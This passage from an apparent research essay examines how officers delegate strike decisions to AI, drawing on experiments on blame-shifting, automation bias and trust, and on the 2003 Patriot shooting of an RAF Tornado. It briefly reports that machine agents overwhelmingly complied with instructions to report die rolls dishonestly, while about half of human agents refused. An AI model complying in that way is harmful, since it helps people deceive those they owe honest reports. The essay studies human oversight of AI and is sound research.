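Several motives could have that effect. She may want to avoid blame from others, such as a board of inquiry or the family on the farm. She may want to avoid guilt, which would trouble her even if nobody found out. Or she may dread choosing, because both options are bad and she could regret either. An officer who fears only blame gains nothing by delegating if everyone will still hold her responsible. One who fears guilt needs only to believe that the machine decided. One who dreads choosing may delegate even to a poor machine.

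### Passing the choice to another person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, used money to measure blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. One student, the decider, could divide 20 points equally, or give 9 each to himself and a second student and 1 each to the other two. He could also pass the choice to the second student, who could not refuse it and would gain as much as he would from the unfair split. In some sessions, one of the other two could then give up a point to take as many as seven points from the rest of the group.

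| Who or what chose the unfair split | Average points taken from the decider | Average points taken from the second student |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second student, after the decider delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the decider delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to another student removed more than two thirds of the punishment, and the deciders seem to have expected this. Of the deciders who could be punished, 56 per cent delegated, compared with 17 per cent of those who could not. Each version had about 35 deciders, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. When other students played the game ten times, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, and the recipients did not punish it more as the rounds went on.

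The die is more like a machine, since nobody can punish it. In the sessions with a die, deciders who took the unfair split themselves lost 4.64 points, so those who left it to the die still bore about 64 per cent of the punishment. With a human delegate they bore about 31 per cent. In the earlier calculation, the rested commander checks a recommendation as long as her share of the loss from a wrong strike, L, is above 50, so she would check at 64 but not at 31. These percentages come from punishments of a few Swiss francs and are not estimates of what an officer would suffer, but they suggest that a delegate who can take the blame is more tempting than one who cannot.

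Bartling and Fischbacher use a simple measure of responsibility to explain who gets punished. People are responsible for a bad result to the extent that their own move made it more likely, and no responsibility is assigned to chance. Suppose observers expect an officer to order a wrong strike in 5 per cent of cases. If she hands the decision to software that they expect to be wrong in 8 per cent, she has raised the risk and is fully responsible for a wrong strike. If they expect the software to be wrong in 3 per cent, she has lowered the risk, and by this measure nobody is responsible. The measure depends on how accurate observers believe the software to be, so its reputation could protect her from punishment whether or not that reputation is justified.

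Still, the students' choice between fairness and greed was easy, unlike the commander's. Mary Steffel, a marketing researcher, and her colleagues studied choices that people would rather not make, in settings that included hotels, meals and business decisions. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'*, people were two or three times as likely to delegate such a choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves.

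In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams used eight experiments to study why people delegate. People delegated difficult decisions regardless of how important the decision was or whether the person taking over had any expertise. They expected to feel both disappointment with a bad result and regret at having chosen it, but only the expected regret led directly to delegation. This makes calibrated reliance harder, because someone who delegates to avoid regret has little reason to ask how accurate the delegate is.

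However, Steffel and Williams report in the World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility, so why do so many leaders pass the buck?* (2016) that participants were less likely to delegate if they would still be officially responsible for the result. They also avoided delegating to people of lower status, because they expected to take the blame anyway. Dread of choosing should not by itself produce either result, since delegating would still have spared them the choice. Both conditions normally apply to a commander, who remains responsible for her unit and outranks everyone in it. But a machine has no rank, and it is hard to say whether she would regard it as a subordinate or as a representative of headquarters.

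*Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions* (Edelson, Polania and colleagues, 2018) opens with the example of committing soldiers to battle. It reports widespread "responsibility aversion", a reduced willingness to decide when other people's welfare is at stake. The University of Zurich attributes this to a change in how much certainty people need before they decide, which was largest in those most averse to responsibility. A commander who needs more certainty can send a drone for a second look, but if she has none, a machine's confidence label of "94 per cent" may make her feel certain enough to decide. The same aversion could therefore lead to more checking in a well-equipped headquarters and more deference to the machine in a poorly equipped one, though the study did not test this.

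### Passing the choice to a machine

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) came closer to isolating private motives, because nobody could punish its participants. In two studies, 5,639 people could direct a donation to either a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. Half could instead hand the decision to an AI, and the other half to another participant. Those who handed it over never learned the result. In the second study, the choice was real for some participants and hypothetical for others.

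| | Delegated to a person | Delegated to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First study, mostly students | 6.75% | 17% |
| Second study, Germans and Americans | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Second study, real choice only | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Second study, hypothetical choice only | 20.7% | 25.9% |

Making the choice real increased delegation to the AI and reduced delegation to a person. The reasons people gave in the first study cast some doubt on whether they chose the AI as a more convenient way to escape responsibility. The published percentages work out at 13 people who delegated to the AI to hand over responsibility and 12 who delegated to a person for that reason. Most of the extra delegation to the AI, compared with a person, came from people who said that it would decide better. Thirty people gave this reason for choosing the AI and one for choosing a person, although Hüholt and Szech had told them nothing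 about how good either was.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief was partly an excuse. In the second study, participants who could delegate a real choice to the AI rated its ability at 2.81 out of 5, while those with a hypothetical choice rated it at 2.63. Those who could delegate only to a person rated the AI at 2.47, whether the choice was real or hypothetical. The effect is small, but it suggests that responsibility could also reduce checking by lowering a commander's estimate of p, the chance that the machine is wrong, even if L stays the same. She would then sincerely report that she trusts the system.

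Participants who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference was larger with the AI. But people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. More than two thirds of participants made the decision themselves even when they could delegate it to the AI.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes a money-sharing experiment in which people who involved an AI in the decision gave the recipient significantly less. People with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve the AI, which makes sense if they would otherwise have felt guiltier about keeping the money.

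How people instruct a machine also affects how honest they are. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the numbers they reported from private die rolls, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them. When they had to write a rule stating which number to report for each roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. When they chose example data to train the machine, about half did. When they used a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15 per cent set it to full accuracy.

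Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. A written rule such as "report a six when the die shows a one" is plainly a lie, while a dial lets people profit without spelling one out. They counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, but some people may not have seen a middle setting that way, so the 15 per cent probably exaggerates the change. In a second experiment, in which delegating was voluntary, about half delegated with each kind of instruction, but those who used the dial asked for more cheating.

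The commander's evening order could be a rule or a slider setting. She might find it hard to sign a rule that accepted two wrong strikes a night, but easy to move a slider towards "fewer missed launchers", although the effect on the farm could be the same. Human subordinates can also object to an order. In a later experiment, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. About half of the human agents refused requests for complete dishonesty, even though they lost money by refusing, while the machines overwhelmingly complied. But people asked for about as much cheating from humans as from machines, so having a machine available did not by itself make their instructions more dishonest.

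### Whether observers blame people less

In the experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then decided whether another player's pay should depend on the participant's own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The affected player could then reward or punish the participant for the decision. When the delegate did well, the player's response did not depend on whether the delegate was human. When the delegate did badly, players treated participants who had delegated to a machine significantly better than those who had delegated to a person.

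This seems to contradict the Zurich result, in which leaving the choice to a die brought more punishment than leaving it to a person, but the two experiments involved different kinds of wrong. The second student in Zurich had chosen to be greedy and could be punished for it, whereas the delegates in Feier and colleagues' experiment had only got puzzles wrong. Observers may think that nobody could have foreseen a machine's error, but that someone who delegates to a colleague should have picked a better one. A misclassified lorry is more like a failed puzzle than a greedy choice, so the commander could well be treated more leniently for following software than for following a careless intelligence officer.

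Participants did not take advantage of this and were no more likely to delegate to the machine than to a person. They mainly considered which choice would be better for the affected player. Unlike the Zurich students, they did not play repeated rounds in which they could learn what others punished. Military officers can learn this, because they see what happens to colleagues after an inquiry. If boards repeatedly excuse those who followed the software, officers will probably learn to follow it.

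Other research on blame is mixed. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally bad accident, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly when the car was automated. People could likewise judge a wrong strike either more or less harshly when a machine was involved, particularly if the public already distrusts the system.

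### Cadets with machine advisers

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had military cadets act as drone operators, with AI systems involved in morally difficult decisions. The cadets rated themselves less responsible when they worked with either of two AI systems. An implicit measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome, rose in the morally difficult cases.

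Implicit measures of this kind avoid asking people directly how responsible they feel. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*, for example, Caspar and colleagues had people give or withhold a painful shock, either by choice or under orders, and then estimate the interval that followed each action. Researchers usually take a shorter estimate as a sign of stronger agency. An officer could therefore say that the machine shared the responsibility and still experience the strike as her own act. Some Israeli officers have described feeling more emotionally distant from AI-assisted strikes, which would fit the drop in the cadets' ratings better than the rise in their implicit agency.

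People who feel less responsible may still make the same decisions. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) measured the decisions themselves. In the study, 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a talking robot or a human adviser in simulated command exercises. They then faced a fictional war in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. After they chose, the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths.

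Of the 41 cadets advised by a robot, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of these 30 changed again, 16 of them returning to their original answer. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed only because they had to answer again. Many followed two opposite recommendations in a row, which also suggests that they cared little about an imaginary war. But the robot had about as much influence as the human, which counts against the idea that cadets use machines in particular to avoid responsibility.

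*Do AI enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, describes realistic exercises in which participants decided whether to use lethal force. The researchers concluded that people may sometimes give an AI's information no weight, contrary to the usual assumption, and called for more research on when this happens. An officer who ignores the system cannot be using it to avoid responsibility, but she may miss a good warning.

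### Reluctance to let machines decide

Many people object to machines making moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech review work by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who found this objection in driving, law, medicine and military affairs. It persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well, apparently because people think that machines cannot fully think or feel.

Most of these participants judged hypothetical cases as outsiders. Hüholt and Szech argue that preferences change when people face the decision themselves and can avoid it by leaving it to a machine. This would explain why officers drawn from a public that wants humans in control might be glad to give up some of that control.

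But role does not explain everything. Feier and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people who had to decide for themselves strongly avoided giving an algorithm tasks that affected someone else's pay. The tasks were mathematical and had right answers, while the choice between a mosquito net and vitamins had none. Perhaps people keep decisions that they think they can get right and give up those that will trouble them either way. If so, the commander would be more willing to let software judge how many civilian deaths a launcher is worth than whether the vehicle is a launcher. This is a guess from two experiments, but it is worth testing because most armed forces would rather have software identify the launcher and the commander weigh the deaths.

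### When accountability makes people check

Accountability gives a commander a reason to examine the evidence before firing if she expects to have to explain what she looked at. It can also give her a reason to agree with the system, if she expects to have to explain any disagreement. A rule that merely makes her "accountable" does not specify which explanation she will have to give.

There is some evidence that a personal stake in being right improves judgement. Payment and feedback together made Shaw and Nave's participants better at judging when to follow the chatbot. Steffel and Williams's experiments support the same conclusion about delegation, since people kept more decisions for themselves when they remained officially responsible for the result.

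A review passage on human-machine teams describes a study in which people judged a human or artificial drone pilot that had to choose between launching a strike that endangered a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. Participants held the human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but held artificial agents about equally responsible for either choice.

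A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a recommendation could change which choice the commander expects to bring her less blame. Let q be her own estimate of the chance that the vehicle is a launcher, F the blame she expects for a wrong strike, and R the blame she expects for letting a launcher escape. Her expected blame is (1 − q) × F if she fires and q × R if she refuses. Firing therefore brings less expected blame when q is greater than F / (F + R).

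Suppose that, without a machine, the blame for a mistaken strike (F) is 100 and the blame for letting a target escape (R) is 40. The officer then fires only if she is more than 71 per cent sure of the target. If software recommends the strike, following it reduces the blame for a mistake to 64, while wrongly overruling it doubles the blame for an escape to 80. Her threshold falls to 44 per cent, so she might fire at a vehicle she thinks is more likely to be a lorry, even if she had checked everything and noticed every discrepancy. Requiring more checking would therefore not solve the problem. Her superiors would have to treat a well-founded refusal no more harshly than a well-founded approval.

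### Legal duty and the moral crumple zone

Delegating a decision to software does not relieve a commander of her legal duties. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This rule concerns crimes by people, and software cannot commit a crime. But Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Signing an order that lets a battery fire on the software's classifications until dawn is a decision to attack, so the commander who signs it still has this duty.

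She still has some legal protection. An honest and reasonable mistake is generally not a war crime, and what is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. If the launcher may leave in ten minutes and the only drone is busy, she can argue that accepting the recommendation was reasonable. Her argument is stronger if her superiors approved the system and set the pace.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to blame a commander for what a machine does. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) describes Robert Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. Sparrow argued that neither the programmer nor the commander could justly bear moral responsibility for an act they did not control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense, which leaves a "responsibility gap". Others reply that a supervisor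 can be responsible for a machine as she is for subordinates. Sparrow's argument is weaker for a commander who approves each strike from a command post than for one who launched an aircraft and lost control of it.

Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, feared the reverse of Sparrow's gap. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its makers. Feier and colleagues cite her concern alongside their own finding that delegators escape punishment. Both can happen, since an observer may excuse someone who chose a machine that failed, while an institution that needs a culprit may blame the officer who signed the approval.

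An officer who expects to be the crumple zone has good reason to avoid a mistake but may be unable to. In the earlier calculation, suppose that L stays at 100, p at 0.05 and c at 2, but she has so little time and information that a check would reveal only one error in five. The check is then worth 1 to her, which is less than c, so she would not make it. Raising the penalty by half raises the check's value only to 1.5, which is still too low. The harsher penalty would, however, make her less willing to fire. With F at 150 and R at 40, she would need to be 79 per cent sure instead of 71, and she would refuse more strikes, including right ones, without having examined any of them better.

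## Experiments and surveys on military decisions

### Friend or enemy

Few researchers have tested reliance on machines with a military task, and fewer still have tested military personnel. In the largest test, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether the aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Participants learned three distinguishing features of the wings and tail, practised on five pictures with feedback, and then judged ten more. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and could not see the whole aircraft. After most answers, an AI system or a human analyst gave an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing,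 and randomized whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice, compared with 25 per cent for people in the middle of the range and 16 per cent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

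If the curve holds for officers, an officer who has just taken a two-day course on new software may be close to its peak. But the curve tracks general knowledge of AI rather than time spent with one system, and it counts every changed answer, whether the change corrected a mistake or introduced one. There is also little data at the expert end, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

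Most participants could barely do the task. They identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to a tested system's, so changing it is not necessarily overreliance. People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. The skilled group also took more notice of how well tested the AI was, changing about 20 per cent of their answers when told it was extensively tested and 16 per cent when told it was still in testing. When the advice came from a well-trained human analyst, people changed about 24 per cent of their answers regardless of how well they had done in practice.

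### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
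| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |

 

The raw percentages all use the easier rounds as their base, because in those rounds the picture showed enough to settle the answer. Each person had five easier rounds. Of the nine versions of a round, four had AI advice (two right and two wrong), four had a human analyst's advice and one had none. This should give about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice for the civilians and 524 for the cadets. The actual numbers are close, so the base seems to include rounds in which the AI was right. Nobody can follow wrong advice in those rounds, so 9.0 and 3.9 per cent understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it.

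The adjusted estimates use only the rounds with wrong advice, 870 across both groups, and allow for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background. They are about twice the raw figures, mainly because they are percentages of about half as many rounds. Cadets made so few errors that their estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. The interval for civilians is 15.0 to 21.3 per cent.

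The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If half the advice was correct, civilians received about 796 correct recommendations and cadets about 258, and the table would count roughly 90 per cent of these as rejected. People are unlikely to refuse correct advice that often, so the count probably includes many who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were about as reluctant as civilians to follow correct advice, but these figures cannot establish that. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

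### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at identifying aircraft. A cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a reason to overrule the AI that a civilian who is guessing lacks. Adjusting for practice scores only partly deals with this, because five pictures are a crude test of skill. Someone who guesses will get at least three of five right half the time. The practice score did not clearly predict errors in the adjusted analysis, but that may be because it measured skill too poorly to reveal a real effect.

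The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many people had seen chatbots make confident mistakes. Among civilians, the share who thought AI was more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among cadets, it was 7 points smaller. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That argument is reasonable for the first identification, but less so for the decision to trust an AI's advice about it.

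The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43 per cent of them were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of extra credit.

Cadets also learn about AI at West Point, and their average score for AI knowledge was nearly twice the civilians'. But AI background did not predict errors after controlling for the other differences. The analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall in errors, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, because Kahn and colleagues did not train anyone and acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. Horowitz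 told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

In one experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to civilians' answers. The survey assigned the descriptions at random, so differences in the actual advice cannot easily explain the cadets' response. It suggests that they tried to match how much they relied on the adviser to how accurate they thought it was, although the description did not indicate accuracy in this experiment. A commander who relies on a real system because it has been extensively tested is depending on those tests to resemble the conditions she is fighting in.

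The survey bore little resemblance to command. It took a median of 12 minutes, the cadets led nobody, and their mistakes harmed no one. Unlike the Berlin psychologists, who deprived their students of sleep, Kahn and colleagues did not restrict the cadets' sleep. The survey also could not measure omission errors, because the cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Random advice about whether to kill

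People deferred to a machine much more often in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants played drone operators and saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to choose from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile. A reminder that mistakes could kill children encouraged participants to take the task seriously. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

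| | University sample, 135 people | Online sample, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

There were only two possible answers, so a robot that disagreed with a participant could be right only when the participant was wrong. In the first experiment that would be about 28 per cent of the time, so participants would have done better to ignore every disagreement. They were unlikely to discover this because nobody told them whether their answers were right. A robot that was right nine times in ten would have disagreed with people this accurate about four times in the 12 rounds. The random one disagreed about six times, a difference most people would not notice.

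The participants relied on the robot more than its accuracy warranted, but they were not neglecting an available check, because they had only a fading memory of the image and no equivalent of a drone to send for a second look. Their behaviour fits the overtrust account better than the idea that people save effort. Participants in the online experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who thought it more capable than themselves deferred to it more often. In both experiments, people who changed their identification had been less confident in it than people who kept it, and deferring when unsure would be sensible if the adviser were good.

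A friendly robot body was not the main reason participants changed their identifications. A life-size robot had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, participants changed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. Military software usually looks more like the text box.

Participants were less likely to change their answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies. If the commander had a similar tendency, the software's advice would more easily lead her to cancel a correct strike than to order a wrong one. However, the participants came from university and online samples and were not soldiers with experience of identifying targets. Holbrook and colleagues call for studies of people with relevant expertise, and say their task was not particularly stressful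 and did not resemble real military procedures.

The rates from the aircraft survey look much lower than those in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, partly because they are shares of all answers, not just those the adviser contradicted. Across all advisers, people in the nine countries changed 23 per cent of their answers. Random advice would have contradicted their first answer about half the time, so if they rarely changed an answer when the adviser agreed, they changed about 46 per cent of their answers when it disagreed. That is still lower than in the experiments, but the gap is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

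### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close copy of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, the experiments produced strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear. The aversion was strongest when a strike threatened high collateral damage, and it weakened when the system explained its recommendations.

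This fits the prediction that people who expect to be held responsible for a death will keep more of the decision for themselves, rather than the simple claim that high stakes make soldiers use a machine to avoid responsibility. But preferring a human analyst's recommendation is strictly algorithm aversion only if the machine is at least as accurate. If the machine is worse at estimating who else is in a building, soldiers are right to be more cautious about it in those cases.

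One commenter on Schneier's post, citing figures and tables in the paper, wrote that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. In a long war, such anger could make an officer less inclined to question a recommendation to fire, whether it came from a machine or an analyst. Another commenter wondered whether the personnel were more careful because they knew that researchers were watching, and the same could be true of the West Point cadets.

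The tasks were too different to conclude that military experience explains why these personnel resisted AI and Holbrook and colleagues' participants did not. The military personnel judged strikes using a system like one in military use, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants tried to remember a symbol that had been on a screen for less than a second. Giving both groups the same task would separate the effect of experience from the effect of having usable evidence.

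### Which systems officers trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The officers were senior enough to be future generals and admirals, and most were between 36 and 55 years old. Each read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated each from strong distrust to strong trust. In this conjoint experiment, the descriptions randomly combined nine features so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature changed the officers' trust. The features included the system's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulator, and the number of civilians killed.

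Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step of the original five-point scale is 0.25. Civilian deaths affected trust most, and the highest number in the survey lowered it by 0.31 compared with the lowest, a little more than one step. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it than when it was unregulated. It made little difference whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or France also used it.

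These preferences suggest that officers would resist handing strike decisions to a fully autonomous system. An earlier survey of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, the philosopher behind the "responsibility gap", also supports this. Kahn and colleagues summarise it as showing that cadets trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Lushenko (2024) wrote in *Trust but verify*, an early summary of his research, that service members question the merits of teaming with machines. Even so, many of the officers' average ratings were around 0.65, between neutral and moderate trust.

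Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI trusted it more, by 0.14, although this estimate is statistically weak. Lushenko suggests that politicians' approval may help protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If he is right, officers' trust depends partly on who else would answer for a mistake, and a reassuring approval process could make them less careful as well as more willing to use a good system.

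Rank made only a limited difference, which Lushenko attributes to the shared professional culture of senior officers. The survey does not settle whether experience prevents overreliance, because all the officers had served for many years and could not be compared with lieutenants. Long service also does not imply long use of a particular system, since a colonel with 25 years in the Army may have only recently taken over a brigade and its software.

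The survey also asked officers to rate a system after they had read how many civilians its use had killed and how many soldiers it had saved. A commander must decide before knowing either number.

### Why trust ratings do not predict behaviour under strain

Lushenko treats trust as a willingness to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Asking an officer how much she trusts a machine is therefore close to asking for her estimate of p in the earlier calculation, the chance that the machine is wrong. Her opinion of the machine can stay the same while fatigue makes checking harder and less likely to reveal an error, or while a new rule about blame changes her share of the loss. She could give the machine the same trust rating whether rested or exhausted, but check its recommendations half as often when exhausted.

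In the West Point data, general trust in AI was only loosely connected to behaviour. Cadets averaged 0.61 on a scale of trust in AI and civilians 0.59, yet the cadets' adjusted rate of following wrong advice was less than half the civilians' rate. Trust scores did not clearly predict those errors. In the full nine-country survey, people with more trust in AI tended to change their answers more often, and Holbrook and colleagues found a similar pattern with participants' opinions of the robot they had just used. A trust rating may therefore help predict behaviour in the same calm conditions, especially if it concerns a specific machine.

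The cadets' written answers in the robot-adviser study may understate the robot's influence. Some cadets told Tossell and colleagues that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none in the robot group described following its advice blindly, but nearly half of that group changed their answer after hearing it. The robot's argument about saving more lives may have persuaded them even if they did not trust the robot itself. A survey that asked only about trust would have missed this apparent influence.

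Officers also know what their profession expects them to say about human control. Lushenko thinks his method reduces the pressure to give approved answers because each description varies many features at once. However, a survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a real decision, and he acknowledges that his did not recreate the limited sleep and anxiety of a crisis.

### Testing senior officers under strain

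None of these studies tested serving senior officers who were short of sleep and had to answer for their decisions. A command-post exercise would be a good place to test this. Researchers could give the staffs a targeting system with a few planted errors and randomly assign some officers to sleep four hours a night and others seven. They could tell half of each group that a board would question them about both wrong strikes and missed targets and record its findings in their evaluations. Including officers who had joined their staff that week would help test the effect of turnover. Researchers should also offer everyone the option of a standing order letting the system act without further approval, since whether officers accept its advice is weak evidence of whether they would let it act alone.

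Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose rested officers follow 8 per cent of wrong recommendations and the researchers want to detect a doubling to 16 per cent among tired ones. By a standard calculation, they would need about 260 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, each group would have to receive about 5,200 recommendations, or 100 for each of 52 officers. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same officer tend to resemble one another. Planting more errors would shorten the exercise but also teach the officers to distrust the system.

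The experiment would test an officer's fear of blame much better than her fear of having killed someone. A board can put her promotion at risk, but she will still know that the farm in the exercise is only a mark on a map.

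## Accidents and false alarms in air defence and nuclear warning

Accidents have left officers answerable for real deaths, which an exercise cannot do. In 1988 and 2003, American crews with highly automated air-defence systems shot down an Iranian airliner, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing 293 people. In 1983 a Soviet officer had minutes to decide whether to believe a computer warning that American missiles were coming. All these people worked under strain, and recorded data or later testimony gives some idea of how they treated the machine's output.

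### What an accident report can show

Investigators can often reconstruct an accident second by second from recorded data and witness statements, and then propose a plausible cause. They can seldom show how much a strain such as fatigue adds to the risk, because no one investigates the cases where tired crews make the right decision. For example, if crews were tired in nine out of ten mistaken shootings, but also on nine out of ten ordinary watches, tired crews would be no more likely to make this mistake than rested ones.

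Identifying a cause of an accident also does not establish how much it contributed. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado. The Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry listed eight contributory factors without ranking them.

Early official accounts can be badly wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the highest-ranking US officer, first announced that the Iranian airliner was diving outside its usual air corridor. The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Crowe later reviewed Fogarty's report for the defence secretary, so he was judging an event he had already explained to the public.

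### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's system of radars, computers and missiles for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out targets and the crew decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it.

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

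The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their rules of engagement allowed it. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land.

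The crew had little to check the classification against. The Tornado's reply equipment had a fault that its airmen did not know about. The battery could send one kind of query but had not loaded the codes for another, which all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The crew's only available check was to wait, which could have killed them if the threat had been real. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

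The Register (2004) quoted an account that blamed "inexperienced US troops" who relied heavily on technology. The RAF board described the crew as fully trained but criticised the training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised on generic threats instead of learning to recognise false alarms. Fatigue was not among the eight factors, although the crew fired in the middle of the night.

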